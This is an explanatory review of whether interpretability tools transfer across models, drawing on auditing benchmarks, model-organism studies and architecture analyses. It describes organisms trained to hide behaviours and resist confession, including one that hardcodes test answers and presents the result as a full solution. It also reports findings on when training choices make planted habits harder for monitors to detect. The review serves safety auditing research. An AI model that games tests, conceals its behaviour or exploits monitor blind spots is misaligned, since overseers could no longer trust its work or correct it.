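# Can we predict which interpretability tool will work on a new frontier model?

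## What does it mean for an interpretability tool to work?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside a model. An interpretability tool uses a model's internal activations, weights or gradients to explain, detect or change its behaviour. Safety researchers want such tools because a model's own account of itself may be wrong or dishonest. They mostly develop and test them on small open models, whose weights anyone can download, but they worry most about frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, whose weights and design usually stay private. Whether we can learn anything about a frontier model from a good result on a small open one depends partly on what counts as a good result, and researchers use the word "work" in at least three senses.

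### What the tools do

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the running vector for every token and adds its own result to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the vector after layer ℓ is

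h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector, Attn is what a layer's attention part adds (mostly information from other tokens), and MLP is what its feed-forward part adds. This running sum is the residual stream. Activations are the numbers the network computes on a given input, including those in the residual stream. Weights are the numbers learned during training.

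A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples, such as true and false statements, to detect a property. A linear probe scores an activation by how far it lies along a direction in activation space, then compares the score to a threshold. A steering vector is also a direction, but the user adds it to the activations while the model runs to change what the model writes. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) use a common method to find a direction, subtracting the mean activation over 128 harmless instructions from the mean over 128 harmful ones. Adding the resulting "refusal direction" makes a model refuse harmless requests, and projecting it out of the activations makes most models refuse fewer harmful ones.

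A model's output layer normally turns the last vector into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies that layer to a vector from an earlier layer to see which tokens score highest at that stage. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to represent each activation as a few "features" from a large dictionary. People or other models then label each feature based on the texts that activate it. Gradient attribution ranks the parts of the input by how much a slight change in each would change the output.

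An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which introduced the method, trained each oracle on about a million examples using activations from a single model. It then applied the oracle to that model and to fine-tuned (further trained) versions of it.

### Three standards of success

A tool may work in the sense that it reads out a property correctly, as when a lie-detection probe scores high on lies and low on honest answers. This is enough for some purposes, since a monitor that flags lies doesn't need to explain them. But an activation can hold information that no later layer uses. Barez and colleagues give the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing.

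Under a stricter standard, a tool works only if it identifies something that causes the behaviour. Researchers test this by changing the candidate direction or feature and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected. A probe fitted only to decode information can be nearly useless for intervening on the model. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) fitted an ordinary least-squares probe for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. The probe's direction was 84.7 degrees from the direction the researchers found by training on interventions, close to the angle expected between two random directions in so large a space. Adding a penalty on large probe weights, with its strength chosen by intervention tests, reduced the angle to 26.3 degrees.

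The third, practical standard is that the tool should help an auditor, human or AI, reach a correct conclusion that methods that use fewer resources miss. Researchers measure this in auditing games, in which an investigator tries to uncover a behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls the score uplift, meaning how much better the investigator does with the tool than without it.

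Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, report a case in which a tool meets the first standard and fails the third. They trained a model to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases and presenting the result as a full solution. An SAE applied to this model surfaced features with labels such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which were accurate and directly relevant to the hidden behaviour. But the AI investigator that received this output kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding, never tried the one thing that would have exposed the cheating, and failed to identify it. A better investigator might have recognised the labels as a clue. The score in an auditing game depends on the user as well as the tool.

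A tool that changes a model's behaviour doesn't guarantee a useful audit either. In the same experiments, a steering vector meant to make models more honest often led them to confess to misalignment they did not have, and the investigator followed the false leads.

### Why testing needs known answers

Checking a tool against any of these standards requires already knowing the right answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) treats validation as a separate step, after taking a network apart and describing the parts, because a description is only a hypothesis. For example, an SAE feature labeled "deception" may respond to crime novels instead.

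To test tools against known answers, researchers usually use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular behaviour for the tools to find. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) made 720 of them by training copies of a small Google model to say yes or no according to a hidden decision tree. Each input had ten fields, such as a car's brand and horsepower, and the tree used between one and four of them. The researchers planted the rule, so they know exactly which fields decide the answer, but such rules are not very realistic. Sheshadri and colleagues chose behaviours closer to what an auditor might fear, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and also trained the models not to confess.

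Even when researchers train a behavior into a model so that they can test a tool against a known answer, that answer can be wrong. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or it may repeat the claim without believing or disbelieving it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. If the labels are wrong, a lie detector that scores badly on such models may be right. The training method also matters a great deal, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) is named after this problem.

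### Baselines and controls

Suppose an auditor with an SAE finds the hidden behaviour. The SAE deserves credit only if the auditor would not have found it by talking to the model. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder, and they put a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the record of prompts and answers, V the model's own explanation, X a new input, Y the model's decision on it, and W the tool's output. The best possible accuracy in predicting Y rises, when the auditor gets W as well, by at most

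√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows the rest. If it is zero, the tool adds no information about Y, even if its output is accurate.

A test of an interpretability tool needs a black-box baseline, which is a method that uses only prompts and answers and has the same budget. Sheshadri and colleagues planted hidden behaviours in models, including hostility to AI regulation. On one version of the model with that behaviour, their investigator named it in 1 of 16 runs by ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. A black-box method, in which a second model writes many openings for the target to continue, succeeded in 15 of 16.

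Activation oracles should be compared with a baseline that reads only the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case anyone who can read the text could do as well. If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is only weak evidence that the concept is absent, since it can be present in the activations without the oracle putting it into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies this problem.

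Controls test whether the method would have produced the same result on anything. For a steering vector, the simplest control is a random direction of the same size. In Armstrong and colleagues' tests, random directions produced at most about 1% of the refusal that the real direction did. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds an orthogonal direction and one from the wrong layer or source. It counts a steering effect as specific only if every control produces less than half of that effect.

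Random directions are fairly easy to beat, however, because the model's activations vary little along most of them. *SteerCheck* (2026) therefore also draws directions from the eight dimensions in which the activations vary most. Its hardest control rebuilds the steering vector from the same pairs of examples after flipping the sign of each difference at random, which scrambles the labels but keeps the data. Researchers can check probes in a similar way by training a second probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the real probe's, since a flexible enough classifier can fit random labels.

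The broadest control is to run the tool on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They were demonstrating a flaw in the standard analysis of the time, which tested many small regions without correcting for the ones that pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, argues that AI research has the same problem. It collects reports of probes, SAEs, attribution methods and even causal analyses that gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

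The paper's own experiments use BERT, a Google language model from 2018. The researchers trained a linear probe on each layer to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and every layer beat guessing by a wide margin. They then replaced BERT's weights with random numbers, 100 times over, and trained the same probes on each scrambled network. With B random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

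In this test, no layer of the real BERT stood out from the random ones. When the researchers probed for parts of speech instead, only the middle layers stood out.

Random layers scramble the input without destroying it, so a probe can still find traces of a word like "dreadful". The probe may still sort film reviews well, but that does not show that BERT had worked out the sentiment or that the probe had found where. This matters for a lie detector because a probe that only picks up the wording of an answer does nothing that a text classifier could not do with less compute, and it will probably miss a lie in ordinary words. The experiments cover small, old models, and the paper's broader criticism of SAEs and causal methods rests on earlier studies that it cites. But the random-layer control applies to a model of any size.

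### Architecture, model family, base model and checkpoint

A tool that passes all these tests has passed them on a particular model, and the next model may differ in architecture, model family, base model or checkpoint. The architecture is the design of the network. Barez and colleagues mention DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks, whereas a dense transformer uses all of them. A model family is a series that one developer releases under a common name, such as Llama or Qwen. A base model is the particular trained model that someone applies a tool to or fine-tunes to make a variant. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.

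A change of "architecture" reported in a paper is often a change of base model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), for instance, uses the term for a comparison of a Llama model with a Qwen model. Both are dense transformers of broadly similar design, but they differ in their training data, their fine-tuning, and their tokenizers, which may split the same sentence into different tokens. If a tool does worse on the Qwen model, any of these differences may be the reason. If it does equally well, that is evidence that it can handle a change of base model, but little evidence about whether it would work on a mixture-of-experts model.

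Even within one model family, a tool that works on one model may not work as well on another. Armstrong and colleagues used the same method, with fresh labels each time, to build a sentiment probe for each of 11 models. Accuracy was 94% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 67% in the 1.5-billion-parameter version, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What goes wrong without a new test

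A hypothetical probe detects 90% of model A's lies and falsely flags 1% of its honest answers. On model B, a fine-tuned variant of A, the same probe with the same threshold detects 60% of lies and falsely flags 5% of honest answers. Suppose each model gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are lies.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lies caught | 90 | 60 |
| Lies missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 99 | 495 |
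| Share of alarms that are real lies | 48% | 11% |

An owner who never re-tested sees 555 alarms on model B and, using the old error rates, would estimate about 510 lies, five times the true number. The owner might conclude that model B is far less honest than model A, although the two lie equally often. Checking every alarm by hand would correct this overestimate but still leave a worse mistake. The owner would find 60 real lies, assume that these were 90% of the total, and conclude that about 7 had gone undetected, when the true number was 40.

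A new threshold would not fix this probe, because raising it until false alarms fell back to 1% could only lower detection further, to 60% at best. In milder cases, all the scores shift in the same direction, so detection and false alarms rise or fall together, and a new threshold does help. Such shifts can happen without a new model. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards, and set their thresholds to allow 5% false alarms on curated harmless prompts. On prompts from real users, the false alarm rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

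The threshold can also be wrong from the start. A well-known deception probe had a published detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set its threshold, and the detection rate fell to 73.2% when they corrected it.

If model B is open, the probe's owner can discover the drop by collecting labelled lies from it and running the probe on them. Such lies are hard to get from a frontier model. Researchers can prompt or train a model to lie, but they have no ground truth for natural misbehaviour. As Cooney and colleagues put it, "we lack examples of the scenarios we may care most about". *Would this change your answer?* acknowledges that it is unclear whether a tool's uplift on implanted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

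The probe is also hard to run. Every tool described here needs a model's activations, weights or gradients, and someone who can only send prompts has none of these. Outside tests therefore concentrate on open models. Sheshadri and colleagues drew their main results from one open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Cooney and colleagues tested prompted lying on 31 open-weight models, some of them very large. *Activation Oracles* included one closed model among its four, Claude Haiku 3.5, though it was from the small end of Anthropic's range.

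## How much do tool results change with the model, the task and the training method?

A tool's results can differ between two models in two ways. The table illustrates both with two invented tools that search for hidden behaviours. It shows the share of behaviours each tool finds in model A, then two possible outcomes for model B.

| | Model A | Model B, if only the level changes | Model B, if the ranking changes |
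|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Tool 2 | 60% | 30% | 65% |

If only the level changes, both tools do 30 points worse on model B. An auditor who tested them on model A would overestimate tool 1 but would still be right to choose it. If the ranking changes, the same auditor would choose tool 1 and find 50% of the behaviours, when tool 2 would have found 65%. Either change makes error rates from model A inaccurate for model B, but only a change in ranking affects which tool to choose.

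To put this more generally, let s(t, m) be the score of tool t on model m, and split it into four parts:

s(t, m) = μ + a_t + b_m + c_tm

Here μ is the overall average, a_t is how much better or worse the tool is than other tools across all models, b_m is how easy the model is for tools in general, and c_tm is how well this tool suits this model. A change in b_m shifts every tool's result by the same amount. Two tools change order only if the difference between their c terms outweighs the difference between their a terms. The same formula works with tasks or training methods in place of models.

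Chance can also change which of two tools ranks higher. A tool that succeeds half the time will often succeed in 6 or 10 of 16 runs. If a model is so hard that every tool scores close to zero, the scores barely differ and there is little ranking to change.

### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

*The Model Organism Lottery* tests whether a tool's score depends on how researchers put a behaviour into a model. The researchers trained 61 model organisms from two open models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo2-1B and Google's gemma-3-1b-it. Each organism had one of three harmless behaviours: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in conversations about military matters.

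The researchers used seven training methods. Three fine-tune a finished model, using either example chats that show the habit, documents such as news articles and advertisements that include it, or pairs of answers in which the preferred answer shows it (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Another three are the same methods with an equal amount of unrelated data added. The seventh, "integrated" method repeats a stage of OLMo's original training, whose data are public, after altering or adding less than 2.5% of its roughly 378,000 preference pairs. Of the seven, it comes closest to how a model might pick up a habit that nobody intended.

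An organism that mentions submarines all the time is easier to catch than one that rarely does. The researchers therefore adjusted the training until organisms with the same habit showed it about equally often, on roughly 30% of cake questions, 12% of food questions and 75% of military ones. (OLMo mentioned submarines in 21% of its military answers even before this training.)

They then tried four tools: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes in representation between layers. In the main tests, they applied each tool to the difference between the organism's activations and those of a reference model without the habit. For oracles and steering, a language model that had not been told the habit guessed it from the tool's output, and a second model judged the guess.

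Tool scores varied widely even though the behaviour rates matched. The logit lens score was the total probability the lens gave to words related to the habit. For OLMo organisms with the submarine habit, it was 0.69 after training on example chats alone and 0.03 after integrated training. The integrated organism nevertheless mentioned submarines slightly more often, in 80.5% of military answers compared with 75.2%. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time across all directly trained organisms and 10.8% of the time in integrated ones.

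The habits were even harder to find in models trained by distillation. The researchers trained a clean copy of one base model on the answers of an organism built from the other, so an OLMo "student" learned from a Gemma "teacher" or the reverse. Oracles were right about these students 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for directly trained organisms. When the teacher had learned its habit through DPO, the figure was 5.6%. The researchers suggest that the usual fine-tuning data have an unnatural style that leaves traces in the activations, whereas a student's training data contain the habit only within the teacher's ordinary answers.

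Distillation does not always have this effect. Students whose teachers had the habit only because of an instruction in their prompt were among the easier models for oracles. But some of those students showed the habit where they shouldn't, or revealed it in ordinary output, so that comparison is less clean.

When the researchers had a language model write new submarine data, the organisms trained on it were generally harder to read with the logit lens and steering, although they showed the behaviour at the same rate. Mixing unrelated data into the training data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it substantially lowered the oracles' accuracy in two, substantially raised it in two and left it about the same in four.

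The differences between training methods are probably not due to chance. When the researchers retrained the OLMo cake organisms on the same data in two other random orders, the scores varied much less than they did between training methods. But they did this only for the cake habit, which the tools were generally bad at finding, so the scores had less room to vary than for submarines.

The paper also reports that its rankings of training methods (not tools) by how readable an organism each one produces sometimes changed with the base model. For the Italian food habit, oracles and steering gave similar orders on OLMo and Gemma. For the cake habit the orders differed substantially, and for submarines the picture was mixed. So an organism that makes an easy test on one base model may make a hard one on another. We can't tell from this whether oracles would beat steering on OLMo and lose to it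 on Gemma. The paper could hardly settle that, because it scores oracles by accuracy, steering on a scale from 1 to 5, and the lenses by probability.

Most of the better scores also depended on subtracting a reference model's activations. The logit lens scored 0.69 on one organism with this subtraction, but about 0.00001 on that organism's activations alone. Developers usually have earlier checkpoints of their models, but these may already have the behaviour, and outsiders usually have no checkpoints.

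These results come from very small models with harmless habits. The researchers say such models are probably too small for sophisticated behaviour such as deception, and they recommend repeating the work on larger ones. The results are still the best-controlled evidence that a tool's score can change severalfold when the base model and the visible behaviour stay the same.

### Different behaviours and different investigators

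AuditBench, the benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, uses a much larger model and more worrying behaviours, with less control over how strongly each organism shows them. It contains 56 organisms built on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained each of 14 behaviours into the model in two ways, using either example chats or 40,000 synthetic documents describing the behaviour. They then trained every organism not to confess, using either ordinary fine-tuning on clean answers or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also uses confessions as examples of what not to do.

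The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. At the end, it could name up to ten suspected behaviours. The researchers ran every configuration 16 times on every organism.

In the results published in March 2026, the agent found the behaviour in about 37% of runs with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues later found a mistake in the data for the KTO organisms. On average, 11% of the training pairs had a user's message where the model's answer should have been, and the organisms had learned to write the user's next message. They corrected the data, retrained those organisms and ran everything again. The agent's success rate with chat alone hardly changed, at 35.5%, and with the three best tools it was between 51.6% and 58.0%.

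Those best results came from "scaffolded" black-box tools, in which a second model writes many varied prompts and gives all the answers to the investigator. One such tool gets the target to write the user's side of a conversation, and another gets it to continue raw text outside the chat format. White-box tools, which use the target's internals, did less well. The best of them, activation oracles, beat chat alone for 8 of the 14 behaviours on document-trained organisms with ordinary training against confession.

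This comparison favours the black-box tools somewhat. The SAE, logit lens and oracle tools returned fixed output from 50 prompts that the researchers chose in advance, while the scaffolded black-box tools could write up to 100 new scenarios per call, following a hint from the investigator. The result therefore compares the tools as they were set up, and does not show that examining a model's internals is less useful than prompting it.

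The best tool depended on the behaviour. With an activation oracle, the investigator discovered one organism's hostility to AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs. Another organism gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped the investigator discover this, but when it could have the organism write user messages, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the training method. The organism had learned from conversations with people who said they worked at Anthropic, and it wrote as one of them when it had to play the user. The investigator needed no extra tool to discover flattery, because the flattering organism did it in ordinary chat.

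The investigator's success rate varied greatly with the training method. Averaged over tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained organisms with ordinary training against confession, and in 22.2% on chat-trained organisms with KTO. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. However, *The Model Organism Lottery* points out that Sheshadri and colleagues did not match how strongly the organisms showed them, so some of this gap may reflect weaker behaviour rather than better concealment.

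The evidence that the ranking of tools changed is weaker. On the chat-trained KTO organisms, 9 of the 12 tools scored below chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that techniques which help on easier targets often hurt on these. But each tool had only 224 runs on this group (14 organisms, 16 runs each), so the difference between two tools has a standard error of up to about 4 points. All 12 comparisons also use the same chat-only score, so if that score were high by chance, most of the tools would fall below it. It is safer to conclude that the tools that did well on easier targets lost their advantage, so knowing which tool was best on those targets would be of little help to an auditor facing a model like these.

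Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by checking whether each tool's output contained evidence of the behaviour. Tools that passed this test often failed to help the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. One reason is that agents left tools unused. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could have the target continue raw text, it never did so. Another reason is that a tool's output can distract the agent. One tool provided summaries of conversations that an automated auditor called Petri had held with the target. Agents that read these summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that the other agents almost never raised.

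Investigators can also misread clear evidence. One model organism became more and more excitable as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but investigators called it sycophancy.

This gap complicates any ranking of tools, because a tool that now looks useless could rank higher with a better investigator, even if the tool and the target stayed the same. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that a tool's packaging may matter less as agents become more capable.

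Sheshadri and colleagues trained the same behaviours into a second base model, Qwen, but they report no results for the auditing tools on it, so their results don't show whether the ranking of tools depends on Llama. For the Qwen models, they report how strongly each behaviour appears and how often the model confesses. The paper calls the base model Qwen 3 14B, while their blog post calls it Qwen3-32B. The trained models are public, so anyone with enough computing power could run the comparison.

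### Harder tasks and misleading explanations

Pando, the benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, gives every method the same inputs. All 720 of its organisms come from one base model, Gemma-2-2B, so it can't show how results change with the base model. It can separate the effects of the task and the training, because the researchers varied each while holding the rest fixed. They made 20 organisms for each combination of three scenarios (buying a car, choosing a film and violating a safety policy), four levels of complexity for the hidden rule, and three kinds of training. Some organisms learned to explain their decisions correctly, some to give a false explanation that cites irrelevant fields, and some to give no explanation.

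A language model received ten decisions by an organism, along with the output of at most one tool on the same ten inputs, and proposed a rule to explain the decisions. Another model used that rule to predict the organism's decisions on new inputs. Random guessing would be right about half the time. The table gives average accuracy for the main methods.

| Extra information | Correct explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
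|---|---|---|---|
| None (ten decisions only) | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Organism's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

The only interpretability tools that reliably beat the baseline were plain gradients and relevance patching, a form of gradient attribution that changes how the gradient passes back through the network.

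Asking the organism to explain itself went from the best method in the table to the worst, depending only on what the researchers had trained it to say. The base model, scenarios and type of rule did not change. Asking is a black-box method, however, and the interpretability tools stayed in nearly the same order, with gradients ahead and the others close to the baseline.

The scenario made a difference of less than 5 points for any method, but the complexity of the rule mattered much more. On organisms trained without explanations, relevance patching led to 96.6% accuracy for rules with one field and 60.8% for rules with four, a fall of 36 points. Its lead over the baseline was at most 6.5 points at any complexity. The complexity of the rule is therefore a much better predictor of the score here than the choice of tool.

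Zhong and colleagues also examined why the tools differ, by analysing the importance scores that each tool gave to each field in part of the car scenario. Whether a field was really part of the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in scores with relevance patching and about 2% with the logit lens. With the logit lens, 47% of the variation was explained by which field was being scored, so a field such as colour or brand tended to get a similar score whatever rule the organism had learned. This suggests that the logit lens did not do poorly just because of the particular rules tested.

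The gradient methods' lead is also smaller than it first looks. One baseline used no language model and didn't look inside the organism. It generated 200,000 random decision trees, kept those that agreed with the ten known decisions, and took a vote. It reached 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with false ones, about as good as the gradient methods on the second group. However, it relied on the fact that the rule was a decision tree, which an auditor of a real model would not know.

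### Changing the base model

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, compare methods on four models from different families: Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small. One half of the benchmark concerns circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task. To test a proposed circuit, the researchers leave it alone and replace the activations in the rest of the network with those from an altered input. If the circuit really does the work, the model's answer should hardly change. They define the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N as

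f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m measures how strongly the model favours one answer over another, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference, and 0 means that it reproduces none of it.

Testing a method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, gives a curve of f and two scores. One is the area under the curve, which rewards finding components that help the model do the task. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which rewards finding every component that matters, including those that push the model towards a wrong answer. A method can do well on one score and badly on the other, so two auditors with different goals could disagree about which method is best for the same model and task.

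Their tasks show why it is hard to separate the effect of a model from that of a task. In one task, the model completes sentences like "Anna and Paul went to the shop, and Paul gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Anna". GPT-2 Small gets 92% of these right, while the much larger Llama model gets 71%. But GPT-2 Small gets 0% on addition and 6% on simple multiple-choice questions, where Llama gets 96% and 92%. Because GPT-2 Small can't add, there is no point in looking for its addition circuit. The results therefore don't cover every combination of model and task, and if a method has a better average on Llama than on GPT-2 Small, the difference may come from the tasks. Frontier models raise a similar problem, because the behaviours that matter most in them may not exist in any model small enough to test with little compute.

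Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep were best at finding circuits. The other half of the benchmark tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list. A supervised method, which learns the location from examples, did best there, and SAE features did no better than the raw numbers in the activations.

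This last result fits with the others. In Pando, SAE features added nothing to the ten known decisions. On AuditBench, they helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. *The Model Organism Lottery* left them out of its main results because only 1 of 12 organisms gave a signal above the noise. These benchmarks use different base models, tasks, scores and SAEs. If rankings were entirely specific to a model, we would not expect one kind of tool to give weak or mixed results so regularly. This is some evidence that a tool's general quality, the a term in the formula, is real, at least for weaker tools.

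The clearest case of rankings changing comes from research on image models. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues tested 11 attribution methods, which score each part of an image by how much it contributed to the model's decision. They tested the methods on three models: ResNet-50, a convolutional network; ViT-Base, a transformer; and CLIP, which uses the same transformer design but learned by matching images to captions. The images came from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and ten medical datasets. For each model and dataset, they ranked the methods on six measures and averaged the ranks, so 1 is best and 11 is worst.

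Grad-CAM, which works from the activations of a late layer, came first overall among 11 methods on ViT-Base, a transformer. On ResNet-50 it came fourth, and its average rank worsened from 2.67 on photographs to 7.78 on CT scans. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of the image, was the best method for eye scans on ResNet-50 but came last overall on ViT-Base.

The ranking of methods changed again on CLIP, where the best was occlusion, which covers patches of the image and measures how the model's confidence changes. ViT-Base and CLIP share an architecture but were trained with different methods and data, so architecture can't explain the change. Differences in tool results between models therefore don't always come from architecture, though some architectures do stop particular tools from working at all.

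We should not rely too heavily on these rankings. Nobody knows the true contribution of each pixel, so the researchers used indirect measures, such as how fast the model's confidence falls when they remove the pixels with the highest scores. These measures also conflict. On ViT-Base, Grad-CAM and a method that combines SmoothGrad with another technique had the same average rank on photographs, but Grad-CAM's explanations changed nearly three times as much when the researchers altered the image slightly. Ranks also don't show how far apart the scores are, so two methods can swap places when their scores differ very little. We also don't know how much of this applies to language models, where auditors look for hidden behaviours rather than parts of an image.

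### Which difference is largest?

The studies differ in what they varied, so they can't all answer this question.

| | Base models with tool results | Behaviours or tasks | Ways of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Model Organism Lottery* | 2 | 3 | 7, plus distillation |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 1 | 14 | 4 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 1 | 3, at 4 levels of complexity | 3 |
| Mueller and colleagues | 4 | 4 | Not varied |
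| Kowsar and colleagues | 3 | 11 image datasets | Differs between models |

The training method has the largest measured effect when the behaviour is held fixed. Changing it lowered the average success rate on AuditBench from 51% to 22%, and distillation lowered the accuracy of activation oracles from 41% to 16% with behaviour rates also matched. The task may matter just as much. On AuditBench, some behaviours are obvious in ordinary chat, while others almost never come up without the right tool. In Pando, making the rule more complex lowered accuracy by more than any choice of tool could raise it. But the tasks in these studies also differ in difficulty and in how often the behaviour appears, so it is harder to tell how much of the effect is due to the tool.

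We know least about the effect of the base model. Of the three studies that plant hidden behaviours in language models, only *The Model Organism Lottery* reports tool results on more than one base model, and both of its models are tiny. The larger effects these studies found for other factors therefore don't show that the base model matters less.

The evidence that tools' performance levels change is strong, but the evidence that their rankings change is patchier. The clear cases of changed rankings are the image models, the AuditBench behaviours that only certain tools could find, and the Pando model organisms that had learned to explain themselves falsely. No study here has shown that the best interpretability tool for one base language model is beaten by another tool on a different base model, but hardly any have tested this.

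Moving to a frontier model changes both the base model and the training method. A behaviour that such a model picked up by itself could come from any stage of training, mixed in with everything else the model learned, rather than from a few thousand example chats added at the end. *The Model Organism Lottery* predicts that habits from earlier stages would be harder to detect, but its experiments altered only one late stage and did not test this. If the prediction is right, tools that do well on ordinary model organisms will tend to do worse on frontier models, and testing them on a second base model with the same kind of fine-tuning would not reveal the problem.

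## Which tools stop working when the architecture changes?

A different training method can make a tool less accurate, but it leaves in place the part of the network that the tool examines. A different architecture can remove that part, or change what it holds so that the tool runs normally but gives wrong answers. Some of these failures are predictable because every tool relies on a few assumptions about how a network's parts fit together. Someone who knows the new architecture can check whether those assumptions still hold before running any test.

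### What each tool assumes

A probe needs a fixed place to read activations, and a steering vector needs a fixed place to change them. This is usually the residual stream after a particular layer. Someone who uses a lie detector that reads layer 20 assumes that each token passes through layer 20 exactly once.

The logit lens sends vectors from earlier layers straight to the output layer. Barez and colleagues point out that this assumes the vectors are already in the format the output layer uses. In an ordinary transformer, only the last layer feeds the output layer directly, so the assumption can fail for earlier layers.

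Some methods attribute a behaviour to particular attention heads, the units inside an attention layer that select which other tokens to draw information from. These methods work only if the model has attention heads and each head does roughly the same job whenever it runs. SAEs and activation oracles work only if the model's activations resemble those they were trained on.

A chain-of-thought monitor reads the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It uses no activations, so it isn't an interpretability tool in the strict sense. But it also depends on the architecture, because it can only catch reasoning that the model writes down.

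The table checks these assumptions for mixture-of-experts models and three other alternatives to the dense transformer. State-space models replace attention with a running memory of fixed size, and hybrids use both. Looped transformers run the same layers several times per token. Diffusion language models fill in a masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. "Tested" means researchers have tried the tool or a close variant in at least one study, "expected" means the prediction follows from the design, and "unknown" means the design isn't enough to make a prediction.

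| Tool | Assumption | Mixture of experts | State-space and hybrid | Looped | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, steering vector | A fixed layer to read or change | Expected: works | Tested: mostly works | Tested (probes): works, but the user must choose a pass | Tested (steering): works when repeated at each step |
| Logit lens | Activations in the output layer's format | Expected: works | Tested (a trained variant): works | Tested: depends on the model and layer | Unknown |
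| Attribution to attention heads | Heads with stable roles | Expected: works, but misses the choice of experts | Expected: fails where there are no heads | Tested: heads keep their roles in small models | Unknown |
| SAE, activation oracle | Training on this model's activations | Expected: works after retraining | Expected: needs retraining, perhaps on the memory | Unknown: may need retraining for each pass | Tested (SAEs): works after changes to the training |
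| Chain-of-thought monitor | Reasoning written as text | Expected: no direct effect | Expected: no direct effect | Expected: weaker if loops add depth | Unknown |

### Mixture-of-experts models and the case for neurons

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router picks a few feed-forward blocks, called experts, to process each token. The chosen experts add their outputs to the residual stream, as an ordinary feed-forward block does. Probes, steering vectors and lenses therefore have the same kind of vector to work on, so the design doesn't rule them out, but they need to be tested again, as they would on any new base model.

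In a mixture-of-experts model, gradient attribution doesn't show what an unused expert would have done, because the very small changes it measures rarely alter which experts the router picks. Studying single neurons, the units inside a feed-forward block, also takes more data, because a neuron is only active when the router picks its expert.

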